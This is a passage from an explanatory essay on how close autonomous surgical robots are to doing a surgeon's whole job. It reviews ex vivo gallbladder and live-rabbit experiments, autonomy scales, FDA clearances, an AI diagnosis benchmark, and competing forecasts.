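The team used two policies. Every three seconds, the high-level policy processed recent images from the camera inside the body and produced an instruction in words, such as "grab gallbladder". The low-level policy turned the instruction into about two seconds of movement. When the high-level policy detected a mistake, it produced a correction instead, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". To teach the robot to recover, the researchers deliberately put it into bad positions, for instance after a missed grasp, and recorded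 how a person got out of them. The training data came from about 17 hours of demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*.

The robot then completed all 17 steps on eight gallbladders it had never seen. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science, so it might well have failed on most of them without this ability. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that it also succeeded when the researchers changed its starting position or added a blood-like dye. In a preliminary comparison, it moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but was about 41% slower. Both used modified instruments that did not actually clip or cut, so that they could work on the same tissue.

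The 100% success rate comes from only eight procedures, so the true failure rate could be as high as about one in three. The abstract describes the robot as working "without human intervention", but people loaded new clips and swapped instruments whenever it paused, a job that a nurse would normally do. Above all, the experiment was ex vivo, on organs that did not breathe or bleed, and the robot did only the clipping and cutting. Someone would still have had to expose the duct and artery and detach the gallbladder from the liver.

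### Learned surgery in living animals

In two of the 2026 studies, researchers tried to widen the use of imitation learning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, trained a robot to do an assistant's job, pulling the thread clear after each of a surgeon's stitches. In a trial, the surgeon and robot together completed 92% of stitches. *SurgVIL* (2026) addresses the shortage of demonstrations by learning from publicly available videos of operations.

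In the most important new result, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to remove the appendix from live rabbits, with one instrument to hold it and another to cut it with an electric current. The team, based mainly at Seoul National University and its hospital, says in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* that no learned policy had cut living tissue this way before. It credits Long and colleagues with using policies trained in simulation for three assistive tasks in a live animal in 2025: holding tissue back, picking up gauze and placing clips.

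The team sought training data in the movements of hand-held surgical instruments, which hospitals do not record. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures with da Vinci robots in 2025, but in a large US sample from 2012 to 2019, about three-quarters of keyhole abdominal operations used hand-held instruments. The team built a small device that clips onto the shaft of an ordinary instrument and measures its angle, its depth and how far its jaws are open. A surgeon could then produce training data while operating normally, without a robot.

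In the first version of the device, the depth reading lagged about a third of a second behind the angle reading, so the recordings combined positions from different moments. In a simulator, the policy lifted the appendix without a safety violation in 81% of attempts when the team had corrected the delays, and in 19% when it had not.

Tests in the simulator also revealed a problem with judging surgical robots from recordings. The team made several versions of the policy by retraining more or less of its vision network. The more they retrained, the better the policy predicted the surgeon's recorded movements and the less safe it became. In the version with the most retraining, the share of attempts in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. A policy that closely copies a surgeon's recorded movements may still behave badly once its own small errors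 lead it into positions the surgeon never reached.

For the live operations, the team trained a new policy on 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits, totaling a little over two hours. They tested it on four other live rabbits in a single day. In each operation, the surgeon put the instruments in place, handed over control and pressed a key to indicate the current phase: approaching the appendix, lifting it, bringing up the cutting instrument or cutting. The surgeon could take back control at any time.

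The policy completed the operation in three of the four rabbits, taking 34, 17 and 15 seconds, without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, a safety limit on the robot's joints stopped the robot at the handover, before the policy had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation with no visible abnormality. While the policy was in control, the instruments stayed within 0.84 mm of their entry points, against a limit of 5 mm, and the current flowed only when the cutting jaws were closed.

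Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and the study had no comparison group. The times run only from reaching for the appendix to cutting through it, and an inflamed human appendix, stuck to the tissue around it, would be much harder to operate on. Still, Yee and colleagues tested a learned policy on a continuous sequence of grasping, lifting and cutting in a living animal, which the ex vivo gallbladder experiment had not done. None of the autonomous robots described here has operated on a living person.

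The team also tested whether training on dead tissue first helps. They trained policies for live rabbits both from scratch and from a version that had learned on rabbit cadavers. Starting from the cadaver version reduced errors when they used only a quarter of the live recordings, but made almost no difference with half or all of them. They concluded that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue. That goes further than their evidence, because they never tried the cadaver-trained policy on a live animal. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that success on removed organs will carry over to live tissue.

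The surgeon pressed the keys because the robot could not reliably recognize which phase the operation had reached. The team had built a program to identify the phase from video, but with the camera used in the live operations, its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time. In the three completed operations, the policy moved the instruments well enough, but a person still had to tell it what to do next, which complicates the idea that dexterity is what will limit surgical robots.

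## What separates these robots from a surgeon's whole job

Operating is only part of a surgeon's job. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists ten tasks in an older profile called *Surgeons*, and only two are purely about the operation. The others include examining patients, checking from their history and test results that an operation is necessary, choosing the procedure, prescribing treatment before and after it, and directing nurses and junior doctors. The number of tasks doesn't show how surgeons divide their time. The American College of Surgeons' *What is the job description for surgeons?* similarly divides the job into diagnosis before the operation, the operation, and care afterwards.

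O*NET OnLine's current profile for one specialty, *Orthopedic Surgeons, Except Pediatric*, lists 15 tasks. It adds interpreting scans and laboratory tests, managing the surgical service, and doing research to develop and test new techniques.

Neither list of tasks mentions a bleeding artery or an organ that isn't where the scan showed it. The closest match is "problem sensitivity", the first item in the older profile's list of abilities, which means the ability to tell that something is wrong or about to go wrong. A surgeon who finds unexpected scar tissue may have to change the plan, make a larger opening or stop.

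The survey's definition of "fully automatable" covers nearly all of this, including the paperwork. It may exclude emotional support, which O*NET lists among a surgeon's activities, because respondents could treat that as an advantage of being human.

### Six levels of autonomy

In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels of automation for medical robots, which differ mainly in how much the human still decides. Engineers already had a scale of automation for road vehicles.

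| Level | What the robot does | Example in surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements | A teleoperated da Vinci |
| 1: robot assistance | Guides or restricts movements while the surgeon keeps continuous control | Software barriers that keep a tool inside a permitted region |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out a task that the surgeon starts and monitors | STAR's stitching in 2016 |
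| 3: conditional autonomy | Produces a plan for the surgeon to choose or approve, then carries it out | TSolution One, which mills bone for joint replacements |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | None in hospitals |
| 5: full autonomy | Performs an entire operation with no human needed | None |

By these definitions, the 2022 version of STAR was at level 3 because it offered the operator a choice of plans. The robot that removed rabbits' appendixes was closer to level 2, since a surgeon had to tell it when each phase began. If "unaided" is read strictly, the survey's respondents were forecasting level 5, which Yang and colleagues placed "in the realm of science fiction" in 2017. Even a level 5 robot might not meet the survey's definition, because the scale leaves out much of a surgeon's work in the clinic and on the ward.

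### Which robots regulators have cleared

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) used a similar scale in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* to classify the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 robots. Of these, 42 were at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. Their scale starts at level 1, so the 42 include teleoperated machines that Yang and colleagues would have put at level 0.

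The three robots at level 3 mill bone in knee and hip surgery, position needles for prostate biopsies, and harvest hair follicles for transplants. The FDA first cleared two of them in 2011 and the third in 2015. Lee and colleagues describe a trend toward greater autonomy, but it comes from new robots at level 2. No new robot reached level 3 in the eight years after 2015. The best-known robot cleared since the review, Intuitive's da Vinci 5 in March 2024, is another teleoperated one.

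Some other papers overstate what these robots can do. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* repeats the finding that 6% of cleared robots are at level 3, but gives suturing as an example of what level 3 robots do, though none of the three cleared at that level sutures. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling, laser eye surgery and radiosurgery (destroying a target with focused radiation) at level 4. The 2017 definitions require a level 4 robot to make medical decisions. The machines used in these procedures carry out decisions a surgeon has already made, so they fit level 3 or below better, and they are further from replacing a surgeon than a rating of 4 out of 5 suggests.

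### Why machines with a fixed plan came first

In all three procedures that *Surgery 4.0* describes, people do the difficult thinking before the machine starts. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, then the laser cuts a flap and reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence. In radiosurgery, the machine delivers a planned dose to a target inside the head. Before a robot mills bone, the surgeon approves a plan and registers the anatomy, which means matching the scan to the patient's position on the table.

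Registration is where a rigid structure helps most. If a bone has the same shape as it had in the scan, one equation converts every point *x* in the plan to its position *x′* in the operating room:

$$x' = Rx + t$$

Here *R* is a rotation and *t* is a shift, and each takes three numbers to specify. With those six numbers, the robot can calculate where every planned cut should go, and if the bone moves, it only has to update them. Bowel has no such equation, because each part can stretch or fold separately from the rest.

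Robots can already operate on some soft tissue, though. The AquaBeam, which the FDA first cleared in 2017, removes prostate tissue with a jet of water once the treatment map is complete. It doesn't have to grasp the prostate, pull it aside or sew it. Robots have had much more trouble with operations in which each movement changes the shape of the tissue they must work on next.

### Diagnosis is further ahead

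The strongest evidence that machines could take over some of a surgeon's judgment comes from a study that Microsoft researchers published in *Science* on October 22, 2026. Their system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

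The test was more realistic than a multiple-choice exam. Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain in *SDBench* that the system starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests until it commits to an answer. A "gatekeeper" program replies from the full case record, and makes up a realistic result if the record doesn't contain the test. A "judge" program rates the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinical experts to work through the case, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

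The physicians were generalists working alone on some of the hardest cases in medicine, so the result does not show that the system would beat a specialist team. It also covers only one of the judgments a surgeon makes. Many patients arrive with a diagnosis, and the surgeon has to decide whether an operation would do the patient more good than harm. An 85-year-old with a weak heart and a slow-growing tumor may be better off without surgery. Two good surgeons might disagree about that, and the case record has no answer to grade them against. As EconoTimes points out, the simulations did not establish the quality of treatment or what happened to patients.

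The system also received its information in words. A surgeon has to feel the abdomen to get the findings that are later written down, and during an operation has to interpret a moving, partly hidden scene within seconds. In the rabbit experiment, software could not reliably identify even the phase of the operation. Diagnosing from a record is a different skill from making judgments during an operation, and there is far better evidence that AI can do the first.

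### What machines still cannot do

Rare complications are hard to learn from demonstrations because few demonstrations contain them. SRT-H, the system that did the clipping and cutting on gallbladders removed from pigs, learned from 34 organs. If a complication occurs once in 1,000 operations, there is about a 97% chance that 34 operations will not include it. The researchers could stage a missed grasp, but not a torn artery, because the organs did not bleed. Animal experiments or simulators might provide examples of some of these emergencies, but a robot trained in a simulator would have to cope with the differences between the simulator and a patient.

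Training data is scarce even for routine work. SRT-H and the rabbit robot learned from hours of demonstrations, while surgeons need five to seven years of specialized medical training after college, according to O*NET. People also start that training with two decades of practice using their hands, and a robot has to learn those skills some other way.

Touch is probably a smaller obstacle than it seems. Yang and colleagues wrote that full autonomy would require technology to replicate an expert's "sensorimotor skills", and surgeons use touch to judge how hard they can pull. But surgeons relied on sight to perform millions of operations with older da Vinci models, which gave them no sense of force. Sensors are also improving. The da Vinci 5 can measure the force its instruments apply, and Lee and colleagues list touch sensing among the features of another cleared robot, the Senhance. Turning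 those readings into the right movement is still hard, and it again depends on training data.

Then someone has to establish that the robot is better. Suppose that a serious complication happens with probability *p* in each operation. The chance of seeing none in *n* operations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and for this to fall below 5%, *n* has to be about 3/*p*:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \gtrsim \frac{3}{p}$$

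To be 95% confident that a robot kills fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 operations without a death. Comparing the robot with human surgeons would take more operations. The gallbladder and rabbit experiments had 12 procedures in total. A robot could be better than surgeons before anyone had proved it, so the lack of proof doesn't by itself make 2053 too early. But without proof, people could still disagree after 2053 about whether the forecast had come true.

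Cost is the condition people most easily forget. O*NET OnLine lists the median pay of orthopedic surgeons in 2024 as at least $115 an hour, the highest figure it reports. If a patient takes up four hours of a surgeon's time, including appointments, that comes to at least $460. A robot that cost $2 million, lasted ten years and did 300 operations a year would cost about $670 per operation, before instruments and repairs. That is more than the surgeon would cost at $115 an hour, but less than at twice that rate. With figures this close, the result depends on how often the hospital uses the robot. If a surgeon has to stand by, the hospital pays for the surgeon as well as the robot.

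### What would only delay their use

The law could keep a capable robot out of hospitals for years without affecting the forecast, which was about feasibility. In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine. A robot at level 5, and possibly level 4, would be a medical device that also practices medicine. Yang and colleagues suggested that the FDA might certify the design while the medical profession licensed the robot, as it does human surgeons.

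Most surgical robots have reached the market by an easier route, in which their makers show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already being sold. Surgical Robotics Technology's *FDA Approved Surgical Robots* (2025) notes that this does not guarantee better outcomes. Only 19 of the 49 robots in Lee and colleagues' review had accompanying data from clinical tests, although all three at level 3 did. More autonomous robots may have to go through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest process. Yang and colleagues cite a survey by the device industry's trade association in which bringing a device to market cost an average of $94 million with premarket approval and $31 million by the usual route. The association had an interest in showing that regulation was expensive, and the survey is well over a decade old.

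Liability is simple for now because the surgeon approves what the robot does and takes responsibility for it. Lee and colleagues doubt that this arrangement will be enough for robots that make more of their own decisions. Patients may also refuse such robots, although Yang and colleagues expected people to accept more risk from medical robots as self-driving cars became common.

These obstacles can also affect feasibility. Strict rules could slow the technology as well as its use, because developers need to operate on patients to collect data from them. Yang and colleagues also warned that surgeons' manual skills may decline as robots do more of the work. That would lower the standard a machine has to beat and leave the supervising surgeon less able to take over in an emergency.

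### Rival predictions

Elon Musk has given one of the earliest dates. On Peter Diamandis's podcast *Moonshots* in January 2026, he predicted that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would be better than the best human surgeons in about three years. He argued that AI software, chips and robotic dexterity are all improving exponentially and multiply one another's effects, and that robots can share what each one learns. Musk runs Tesla, which hopes to sell huge numbers of Optimus robots. His argument about shared learning is sound once many robots are performing surgery, but it doesn't explain how the first ones become good enough to start.

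Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University worked on both STAR and SRT-H, so he has a research record that Musk lacks, but he also has a professional stake in the field's success. When the gallbladder results came out in July 2025, *The Guardian* reported that researchers thought autonomous surgery could be tried on people within a decade. That is a much more modest prediction than Musk's, because a first trial would probably involve one procedure, carefully chosen patients and a surgeon ready to take over. Such a trial could succeed decades before machines could do a surgeon's whole job.

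Surgeons who write about autonomy tend to expect more of it without giving a date. Lee and colleagues, most of whom work in a neurosurgery department, call increasing autonomy "seemingly inevitable" because robots in neighboring fields are already gaining it. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, link interest in autonomous robots to hopes of greater precision and fewer errors. Surgeons also have a personal stake, since they would supervise the machines or compete with them.

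Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more skeptical about the pace. In an August 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, he wrote that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and that robots have nothing comparable to learn from. He proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful now, then letting them collect data as they work. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells parcel-sorting robots built on that approach. He was also part of the STITCH team, which thought fully autonomous surgery might be a very long way off.

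Surgery may be better placed than most manual work to close this gap. If each of the 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025 took two hours, and the hospitals and manufacturer kept and pooled every recording, they would have roughly 700 years of expert movement from that year. The recordings would include thousands of examples of complications that occur once in 1,000 operations.
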